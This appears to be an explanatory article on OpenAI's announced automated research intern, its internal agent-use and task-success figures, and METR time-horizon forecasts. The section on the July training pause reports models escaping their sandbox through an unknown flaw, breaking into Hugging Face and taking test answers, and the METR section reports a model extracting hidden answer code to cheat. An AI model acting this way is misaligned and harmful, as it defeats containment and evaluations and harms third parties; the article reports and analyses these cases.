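# OpenAI's automated research intern and the forecasts of automated AI research

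## What is an automated research intern, and what did OpenAI promise?

An automated research intern is OpenAI's name for an AI system that does part of the work of developing new AI systems. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had one and had therefore met a goal it set in autumn 2025. The announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), gave internal figures on how the company's researchers use AI agents (programs that work through a task step by step, writing and running code) and restated a second goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

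### How the wording changed

OpenAI (2025) first gave the two dates on 28 October 2025 in a livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI*. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke of "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026, which would use a lot of computing power to meaningfully accelerate the company's researchers. By March 2028 he wanted a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously, which he also called a fully automated AI researcher. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the two goals more loosely as "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" and then "a legitimate AI researcher". Pachocki warned that the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman recalled that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before".

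Altman also posted the goals on X. The intern he described in October 2025 was to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. That scale fits what Pachocki had said on the livestream, that models do better on hard problems when they get more computing power to think with. He thought people should be willing to devote entire data centres to problems that really matter.

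The next day, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information singled out the forecast for how specific it was, and called AI that does research to improve itself a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. A week later, OpenAI sounded more confident than it had on the livestream. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it judged its systems closer to 80% of the way to an AI researcher than to 20%, and expected AI to handle tasks that take a person days or weeks "soon". It did not link those task lengths to the intern.

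In March 2026 MIT Technology Review described the planned intern as a system that would take on a few specific research problems by itself. That spring the host of the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* asked Pachocki how he would know that OpenAI had built one. His answer, in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, is the clearest account that anyone at the company gave before the deadline. He said an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions have to be. In 2026 he expected a system that could take a particular technical idea for improving the models and carry it out, or run an evaluation in a different way. He did not expect one that people could simply tell to improve a model's capabilities. For anything larger than aPARTICULAR idea or evaluation, a person would still need to supply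 the overall vision and see which pieces fit together.

The September 2026 definition is close to that answer. OpenAI now used "research intern" to mean a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The September definition differs considerably from the October livestream, though. In October, OpenAI promised that the interns would make its researchers faster, which can be checked by measuring how fast the researchers work. The September definition describes a kind of task instead. A system could meet it without making anybody faster, if checking and correcting its work took up all the time it saved. OpenAI did add that its findings fit a broad impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but the definition doesn't require this. It also leaves out the hundreds of thousands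 of GPUs mentioned in the livestream.

The September description also made the intern less independent. It worked under human direction, whereas in the March description it worked on its problems by itself. In practice, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so human direction often meant more than choosing a problem and leaving the agent alone with it.

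The later wording is more demanding on task length. In October 2025, Pachocki didn't specify how long the intern's tasks would be, and said the models of that time could handle tasks that take people about five hours. Three working days come to 24 hours, nearly five times as long. But OpenAI gave no success rate for tasks of that length. It wrote that the system "can" carry them out, which could be true in some sense even if it completed only one in ten.

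The 2028 goal has also shifted slightly. In October 2025 Pachocki described the researcher as "fully automated". In September 2026 OpenAI described one that would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning, the technique behind current AI, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the researcher would differ from the intern by setting its own research questions and running experiments with less human input. This reading is reasonable and roughly matches what Pachocki said in spring, but OpenAI has not published a test for either the researcher or the intern.

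OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met. It declared success "according to our measurements" without specifying which measurement decided the result or what would have counted as a miss. "OpenAI met its goal" is therefore a weaker statement than it sounds, though it may still be true. Pachocki's two criteria were public about half a year before the deadline, so the company did not invent its definition after seeing the results. Outsiders could hardly have judged the result themselves, because the evidence is inside the company. In *Research acceleration*, a discussion of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, a member of the OpenAI team gave this as the reason for publishing at all, since by default only a few frontier laboratories will see AI improving AI. The figures are more informative than the claim of success, because they bear on questions that the word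 "intern" leaves open.

### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developers make it in a training run, in which a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets slightly better at predicting text or solving problems. The run uses a vast number of chips. Pachocki (2026) calls AI "grown more than designed" for this reason in *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI published on the day of the announcement. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

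Developers can improve the next model by using more computing power or by making better use of what they have. The second route takes ideas, code and many smaller experiments. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more if its training data contained fewer badly written web pages. She writes a filter to remove them, then trains two small models, one with the filter and one without, and compares them on a set of tests, which someone also had to write. If the filter helps, she tries it on a bigger model, because the effect may vanish at a larger scale. If it still helps, it goes into the main training run, where other people watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour. OpenAI describes its own process similarly and adds that a failure at any of these steps can hold up all the work.

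Nearly all of this is work on a computer, and much of it is programming, which AI models are good at. This is why people think AI could speed up its own development. A model that writes filters and runs comparisons helps its makers find improvements sooner. Those improvements go into the next model, which is better at both tasks and perhaps at thinking of new filters and comparisons to try.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI improves its successors, which then improve theirs. The definition does not specify whether each round comes faster than the last, a question covered by a separate body of theory. OpenAI now uses the term so freely that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called 6 September "RSI day" and complained that the company had not bothered to spell out the acronym.

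OpenAI gives two reasons to expect less from the loop than the simple story suggests. First, as agents take over some tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate fill more of the researchers' time and limit how fast the work can go. Second, experiments need chips, so the researcher with the filter may have her code in an hour and then wait a week for a place on the cluster. Pachocki goes further and sees computing power as the main driver of progress over the long run. He thinks new algorithms are largely discoveries that people make as they scale up, and that the groups with the most computing power tend to make more of them. If he is right, a company that doubled its researchers' speed but kept the same chips would make much less than double the progress.

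Pachocki nevertheless expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI directs its research towards that. He says this is because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and because automated researchers could also work on alignment. But he does not think researchers should collectively accelerate the field greatly, especially in the short term. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the signatories of a joint statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted the statement in his newsletter.

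### Activity, success, uplift and pace

People who argue about whether AI is speeding up AI research often mean different quantities. The data filter can separate these quantities.

Suppose the filter would take the researcher two working days on her own. She splits the job among four agents, which run for six hours each. Their **activity** is 24 hours in total, or three agent-workdays of eight running hours. Three of the four tasks come back right and she has to redo the last one herself, so the rate of **task success** is 75%. Including the time she spends on instructions, checking and repairs, the job takes her one day instead of two, an **uplift** of 2x. If the filter then does nothing for the model, the work has not changed the **pace of progress**, meaning how fast model capabilities improve compared with an earlier period.

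Any of these numbers can change without the others changing. If the agents had made no progress all night, activity would still have tripled, but the researcher would have gained nothing. If she had needed two full days to check their work, the success rate would still be 75%, but the uplift would be zero, or 1x in the usual notation. One brilliant suggestion from an agent might add very little to activity and still matter a great deal for the next model.

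Of these, activity is the easiest to count and to misread. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Kahn's article opens by restating this as "more than three days of research output" for each day that the humans work, which is a much stronger claim. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's own appendix similarly warns that activity counts, such as the amount of code its teams write, have an uncertain relationship to research progress.

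OpenAI was less careful about this in November, when it published a second set of figures, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and lists lines of code, research experiments and a score for its models' capability as outputs. Only the capability score measures progress. Researchers write code and run experiments in the hope of making progress, and the useless filter would have added to both counts.

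Task success is closer to what matters. In the November figures, agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, a result that Udinmwen (2026) highlighted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The hours are the time a person would need. An AI's time horizon is also measured in human working time. It is the length of task that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model itself takes.

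To measure the pace of progress, forecasters need a scale that compares models released years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score. The best score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their own versions of the index.

A faster rise on such a scale would still not show that AI was the cause. Anthropic faces this problem in its safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and the gain must plausibly come from AI automating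 that research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. The second condition is harder to check from outside. At OpenAI, for instance, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as the use of agents climbed, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025.

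## What do OpenAI's figures show?

OpenAI's researchers used agents far more in autumn 2026 than at the start of the year, and agent use grew much faster than anything else the company measured. The agents' success rate on tasks lasting a few hours at least doubled between March and October, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing by November.

In these figures, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, some of whom may never train a model. The totals for agent use are slightly too low because the tools change quickly and the company's records don't cover all of them.

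### Spending and running time

OpenAI values agent use at API prices, which are what an outside customer would pay. Its own costs are presumably lower, since it doesn't pay itself a profit margin. At API prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August 2026. One in ten used more than $7,000, so a fairly small group of heavy users probably accounted for much of the total.

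It is harder to say how fast this had grown. Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치*, a Korean guide to the September post, puts the median at $0 in the first week of January and $601 in mid-August. Nobody can calculate a growth rate from zero, and many people would still have been on holiday that week. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, gives a better comparison. It counts the tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and its chatbot, ChatGPT, produced for the company's own employees. The median researcher generated more than 50 times as many in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, so use rose across the company but rose more among researchers.

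The growth continued after August. By October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is a fourfold increase in about two months, which agrees with an outside estimate from early October, Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Emberson estimated this recent doubling time by fitting trends that allow the growth rate to change partway through. The growth can't continue at this rate for long, because after another year of monthly doublings the median researcher would be using almost $10 million of AI a day.

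The heaviest users were already far above the median in the autumn, and Udinmwen puts their use at up to $23,000 a day.

In November, OpenAI also compared its agent use with the cost of human labour. The median researcher's use, at $2,400 a day, comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, roughly what a large American technology company might pay a very senior engineer. That total is based on prices that OpenAI doesn't itself pay. Even if the agents' use is worth as much as an engineer's salary, they don't necessarily do an engineer's work. The total would also rise if researchers switched to a more expensive model and got nothing extra out of it.

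Unlike spending, the agents' running time doesn't depend on prices. Before June 2026, the research organisation's agents together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per workday of human labour, and The Rundown AI reports an October average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. If the two figures are comparable, running time grew by a little over 80% while the median researcher's spending quadrupled.

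This gap has at least two possible explanations. Ordinary researchers may have been catching up with the heavy users, which would raise the median more than the average. The agents may also have used more tokens per hour, or more expensive ones. Either way, the spending figures alone would exaggerate how much more the agents were running.

An average of 5.7 agent-workdays is nearly 46 hours of running time a day, so researchers must have been running several agents at once. More than two thirds of them averaged a daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents. In September, OpenAI's count included subagents, which are agents that another agent starts, so a researcher could reach four with a single instruction, without supervising four separate projects.

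### Code and experiments

One might expect a fourfold increase in agent help between August and October to raise researchers' output, and they did produce a lot more code. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter Grendel1209 (2026) estimated from OpenAI's November charts that agent use had risen roughly tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor eightfold. But the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out, which Grendel1209 found weird. These figures are one reader's approximations from charts, but small reading errors can't explain such a large difference between the trends in code and experiments.

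The levelling out doesn't contradict August's record for experiments per active experimenter, because a figure can still reach a new high as its growth slows. The two counts may also use different denominators. "Active experimenters" presumably leaves out people who ran no experiments. If agents help some of those people run their first one or two, total experiments rise, but the average per active experimenter may fall.

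Still, the most likely explanation is a shortage of chips. In September OpenAI predicted that the supply of chips could matter more as other bottlenecks eased. The autumn figures fit that prediction, although they don't prove it. Researchers may instead have been running fewer, larger experiments, or choosing them better, and a simple count of experiments wouldn't show either change. The stricter security rules that OpenAI introduced in the summer could also have slowed experiments.

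Much of the extra code may also be worth little. Grendel1209 doubts that lines of code track productivity closely, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November post gave some reason to agree. They criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning AI output that looks finished but is careless or padded. Slop, which somebody still has to read, adds to a line count just as good code does. It may add more, since a careless agent can write two hundred lines where a good programmer would write thirty.

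However, the same researchers evidently find agents valuable. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in return for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, which would reduce a team of ten to six. The exact percentage doesn't deserve much weight, because the question was hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that makes agents. But people who thought agents mostly produced slop would be unlikely to give up that much of their team.

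Several support teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions and now spends the time on other improvements. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. This evidence is modest, but it is harder to inflate than a count of lines of code, because researchers whose experiments are still broken have good reason to ask for help.

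### How an AI classifier judged success

OpenAI also had another AI agent, which it calls a classifier, assess whether the agents do what researchers ask of them. The figures on spending, running time and code don't show this.

Each result depends on an estimate of how long the task would have taken a person and a judgment of whether the agent succeeded. The estimate puts the task into a group, such as two to four hours. Judging success requires some evidence of how the task turned out. For the data filter described earlier, the evidence might be that the filter passed its tests and the researcher used it. OpenAI also counted interventions, in which a person stepped in to steer or correct the agent.

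OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome from the September charts, as well as any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 different users. Excluding small samples is sensible because, with only 20 tasks in a group, one extra success would raise the rate by five percentage points, and a few unusually skilled users could determine the result.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes is a bigger problem. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of 100 tasks as successes, 30 as failures and 40 as uncertain. The chart would show a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The omission probably makes agents look better than they are, because success is easiest to verify in the kind of work they do well, such as code that either runs or doesn't. A subtle mistake in an agent's analysis of an experiment may go unnoticed for months.

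The estimates of human time are uncertain too. Epoch AI used AI judges in a similar way to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each contribution to Codex's public code. It warned that these estimates are imperfect and give only an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently. The same caution applies to OpenAI's figures, because an agent that finishes a "four-hour task" hasn't necessarily saved anyone four hours. The researcher might never have done the task without it. And if the classifier's estimates were consistently twice the true time, the tasks labelled two to four hours would actually take one to two. This error would make the agents look more capable than they are, but it would affect March and October alike, so it wouldn't change the trend.

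Another concern is that one AI system is grading another's work. If an agent confidently reports success on a task it didn't properly finish, the classifier may count it as a success. Researchers could check for this by grading a sample of the same tasks. OpenAI describes success rates as potentially more useful than counts of code, but complex to develop and validate.

The September results were fairly general, showing that success rose in several of the groups between January and July but that agents still needed a lot of steering. In November, OpenAI gave the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are averages, and the share varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for checks on training runs to 25% for the code that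 serves models to users.

The September and November rates aren't interchangeable, because a task that came out right after two corrections is a success in the September charts but not in the November ones. The November rate, which counts only unaided successes, is the better measure of whether agents can replace an hour of a researcher's attention. It is also strict, since an interrupted task doesn't count as an unaided success even if the researcher interrupted only to change what she was asking for.

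The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement could come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. This is plausible, since anyone who uses an agent every day for half a year learns what not to give it. But people who trust their agents more will also try them on harder problems, including some that nobody could solve in the time, which could make the improvement look smaller. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. That would affect the results somewhat even within one group, since a routine four-hour job counts the same as a four-hour job that calls for an original idea.

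So it isn't clear whether changes in delegation made the agents' improvement look larger or smaller than it was. OpenAI could find out by giving its October agents the tasks researchers delegated in March. Until then, it is reasonable to think most of the improvement is real. Success rose by more than 20 percentage points in both groups within seven months, and OpenAI's models got considerably better over the same period. For task selection alone to explain the rise, researchers would have had to become remarkably good at picking tasks the agents could do.

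### Can the intern do tasks that take a few days?

The longest tasks for which OpenAI reports a success rate take four to eight hours, or at most one working day, but OpenAI defines a research intern in terms of tasks that take a few days.

The rule about small samples may explain this. If fewer than 50 researchers gave their agents a three-day task in a given period, or if the classifier could seldom tell how such tasks ended, OpenAI would have had nothing to plot. People do attempt long tasks, and Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request for more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. But most of those users are not OpenAI's researchers, and the finding counts requests whether or not the agent completed them.

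One can make a crude guess from the shorter tasks. In October, the unaided success rate for four to eight hours was about three quarters of the rate for two to four hours. If it fell by the same proportion each time the task length doubled, the results would look like this:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours (reported) | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours (reported) | 13% | 35% |
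| 8–16 hours (extrapolated) | 7% | 27% |
| 16–32 hours (extrapolated) | 4% | 20% |

A task of three working days, or 24 hours, falls into the last row. On this guess, agents in October would have finished about one in five such tasks on their own. This is only an illustration, because two data points can't establish how success declines with task length. The true figure could be much lower if long tasks have obstacles that short ones don't, such as an experiment that gives an ambiguous result on the second day. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same November figures to argue that well-known forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real tasks that AI can handle.

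The definition allows for human direction, however, and success with some help is more common than success without it. If over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in March involved an intervention, as they did in the six months before the September post, then the total success rate in March was above 26%, more than double the unaided 13%. The same would apply to longer tasks, because a researcher who checks on her agent every few hours can stop it from spending two days on a mistake it made in the first morning.

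OpenAI's claim is therefore believable in a weak sense. With a person correcting them, its agents very probably complete some tasks that would take a researcher several days. But an employer would expect a human intern to finish most three-day jobs, and the published figures don't show that OpenAI's agents are that reliable. The claim would be much easier to judge if OpenAI published a success rate for tasks of 16 to 32 hours, with and without interventions, even from a small sample.

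### The training pause in July and August

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI deliberately slowed part of its work, a few weeks before it announced that it had met its goal. Forecasts of faster AI research, by contrast, often assume a company will go as fast as it can.

The reason was a security incident. Park says that during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in the company's systems and used it to escape their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took the test answers from its database.

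On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides closed environments for training, and later restored it with significant extra restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a training program reinforces whatever led to good results. Much of a model's ability as an agent comes from this training, so the pause affected work that matters for the next generation of interns.

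Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply, but not to zero, while teams adapted to the new restrictions. Some work resumed under stronger controls. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI continued some experiments with models in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. Most of the computing power for these experiments went to testing the new safety and security measures.

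On 7 August, OpenAI introduced a different kind of restriction. It required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have hacking abilities in the "critical" category of the company's safety policy. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. Researchers switched to other models, whose share of the chips rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline.

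These percentages imply, as a rough estimate, that total computing power fell by only around 2%. If Astra-class models had 100 units before the restriction, they lost 59, and other models gained about 50. Those 50 units were an increase of 17.2%, so the other models started with about 290. The total would then have fallen from about 390 units to a little over 380. This estimate covers only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, and Astra's share was probably already unusually low because of the July restrictions.

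OpenAI concludes that computing power stays valuable when new controls arrive, and that researchers will find other uses for it. This seems right for the August restriction, and it means that a rule about one model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole. Progress may still have slowed, though, even if the amount of computing power used didn't change. Researchers had presumably been using Astra because they thought it was the best use of those chips, so whatever they did instead was probably worth somewhat less to them. The July shutdown shows that a broader restriction can reduce the total amount of computing power used, at least for a few weeks.

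The two-week pause was short compared with the uncertainty in most forecasts, which runs to years, and it applied to one kind of training on one set of models. It matters more as a precedent, because OpenAI says it will slow or stop development again if continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. OpenAI also warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. If it keeps this commitment, pauses could become longer or more frequent as its agents improve, and a forecast that leaves them out would overestimate the speed of progress.

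## Do the tasks agents finish match the task-horizon trend?

OpenAI's agents, working on their own, finish much shorter tasks than the best-known trend in AI capabilities suggests, but the tasks they can finish have been getting longer at about the same rate as the trend. The trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Many forecasts of automated AI research rely on METR's chart of time horizons.

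### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

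METR then gives the AI model the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model is run six times on each task, using software that gives it tools and lets it work over many steps. Programs score the results, and people review suspicious runs because a model sometimes gets a high score by exploiting a fault in the test.

Success falls as tasks get longer. METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0% and 100%. One way to write it is:

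log-odds of success = β × log₂(H ÷ t)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. They are 0 at 50% success and 1.39 at 80%. The task's length is t, and the model's 50% time horizon is H. The slope, β, is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. If a task is as long as the horizon, H ÷ t is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the predicted success rate is 50%.

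*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's original results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two points are enough to work out the slope of the curve. The longer horizon is 5.5 times the shorter one, or about 2.45 doublings, and the log-odds of success fall by 1.39 between them. The slope is therefore about 0.57 per doubling, which is a fairly gentle decline. On this curve, GPT-5 would fail about one in ten tasks that take a person ten minutes, but would complete about a quarter of those that take eight hours.

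A model with a 50% success rate can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher who learned to recognise the tasks it always fails, and stopped assigning them, could raise her success rate to about 75% with the same model.

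### The trend and the limits of the test

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al.), which found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By that summer, the horizon seemed to be growing faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

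In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the estimates after enlarging its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 to 89. The trend became steeper because the same older models did worse on the new mix of tasks and the same recent ones did better. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

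The revision also doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of them. These long tasks matter most for the newest models, because a model that completes nearly all the short ones can only show further improvement on the long ones. METR's results on the enlarged suite become much less certain as the horizons grow:

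| Model | METR's result | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025, revised January 2026 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025, revised January 2026 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025, revised January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |

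Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Because so few tasks were beyond the model, METR could hardly distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the original suite because one or two extra successes on long tasks could significantly lengthen a model's horizon.

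An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of the test. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its horizon as at least 16 hours. METR added the model to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a warning that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Cheating makes the newest results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Discarding those attempts would give 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes would give more than 270. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. For a comparison with real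 work, 11.3 hours is the most sensible of the three, since a researcher who asks for working code can't use a solution that passes a test only by cheating.

METR tried to extend the test in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. One such task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline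 above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

Task length may also be a limited measure. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can usually split a month-long software project into smaller pieces. If agents can do the pieces and keep good records, they might complete a project of several months without having a horizon that long. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task.

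### OpenAI's success rates as a time horizon

OpenAI's November figures allow an estimate of the horizon for real research tasks. In October, agents succeeded unaided on 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour group. That is just below half, so the 50% horizon must be a little shorter than a typical task in that group.

The midpoint of that group, counted in doublings, is 2.8 hours. A 46% success rate corresponds to log-odds of −0.16, so with GPT-5's slope of 0.57, the curve reaches 50% about 0.28 doublings earlier, at 2.3 hours. Because 46% is so close to 50%, any reasonable slope gives a horizon of between two and three hours.

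The slope matters much more for the growth rate. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which raised the log-odds by 1.05, from −1.21 to −0.16. Dividing that increase by the slope gives the number of times the horizon doubled. The same rise in success therefore implies fewer doublings if success declines steeply with task length than if it declines gently.

In OpenAI's March figures, success fell from 23% on two-to-four-hour tasks to 13% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, which suggests a slope of 0.69. In October, it fell from 46% to 35% across the same groups, which suggests a slope of 0.46. GPT-5's slope on METR's tasks lies between these two values.

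| Slope | 50% horizon in October | Doublings since March | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (OpenAI, October) | 2.2 hours | 2.3 | about 95 days |
| 0.57 (GPT-5, METR's tasks) | 2.3 hours | 1.9 | about 115 days |
| 0.69 (OpenAI, March) | 2.4 hours | 1.5 | about 140 days |

The table uses the same slope for both months. If each month has its own slope, the horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, a doubling time of about 150 days. The four-to-eight-hour tasks suggest faster growth, because their log-odds rose by 1.28. With the slopes in the table, that rise would give a doubling time between 77 and 116 days.

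These estimates mostly fall within METR's range, from 89 days for the trend since 2024 to 196 days for the trend since 2019. They come from only two months and two groups of tasks, and researchers may have delegated different work in October than in March. Still, the agents' performance on real research at OpenAI seems to have improved about as fast as METR's trend predicts, at least when measured at 50% success.

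In October 2026, OpenAI's agents did about as well on real work as models released 14 to 18 months earlier did on METR's tasks. On METR's current suite, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 2.0 hours and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 3.6 hours. Pachocki had said a year earlier that models could do tasks of about five hours, but OpenAI's agents finished without help only about a third of the research tasks in the group that includes that length.

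It makes sense to judge the level and the growth rate separately, because they are sensitive to different errors. A consistent error in the classifier's time estimates would change OpenAI's horizon but not its doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found much the same in METR's data. Varying how METR handles human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Just accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to better people, which would affect the growth rate.

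### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam thinks the difference in level is so large that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. He compares horizons at 80% success, where OpenAI's agents look much worse than they do at 50%. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR horizons rather than using METR's own measurements. Forecasters use this conversion to estimate horizons for newer models. It is fitted to models that have both an ECI score and a measured horizon, and can then estimate any other model's horizon from its ECI score.

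For the models that OpenAI and Google used internally, Naam finds that the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress, the ratios are higher, at 111 and 114. He also compares the two companies' real horizons with the converted 80% horizon of the best model available on 1 September 2026, which is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

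Google's figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results. This second case makes it less likely that the gap is due to some peculiarity of OpenAI's classifier or researchers. The two companies' horizons are also very close.

At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress, and a ratio of 133 is about seven doublings, or two and a half years. The larger ratio is a less fair test of METR's method because it compares the work of one company's agents with the estimated ability of the best model anywhere. If Naam used the same 12-minute figure in both comparisons, the estimate for OpenAI's own models would be about 6.6 hours, a quarter of the 26.7 hours estimated for the best model.

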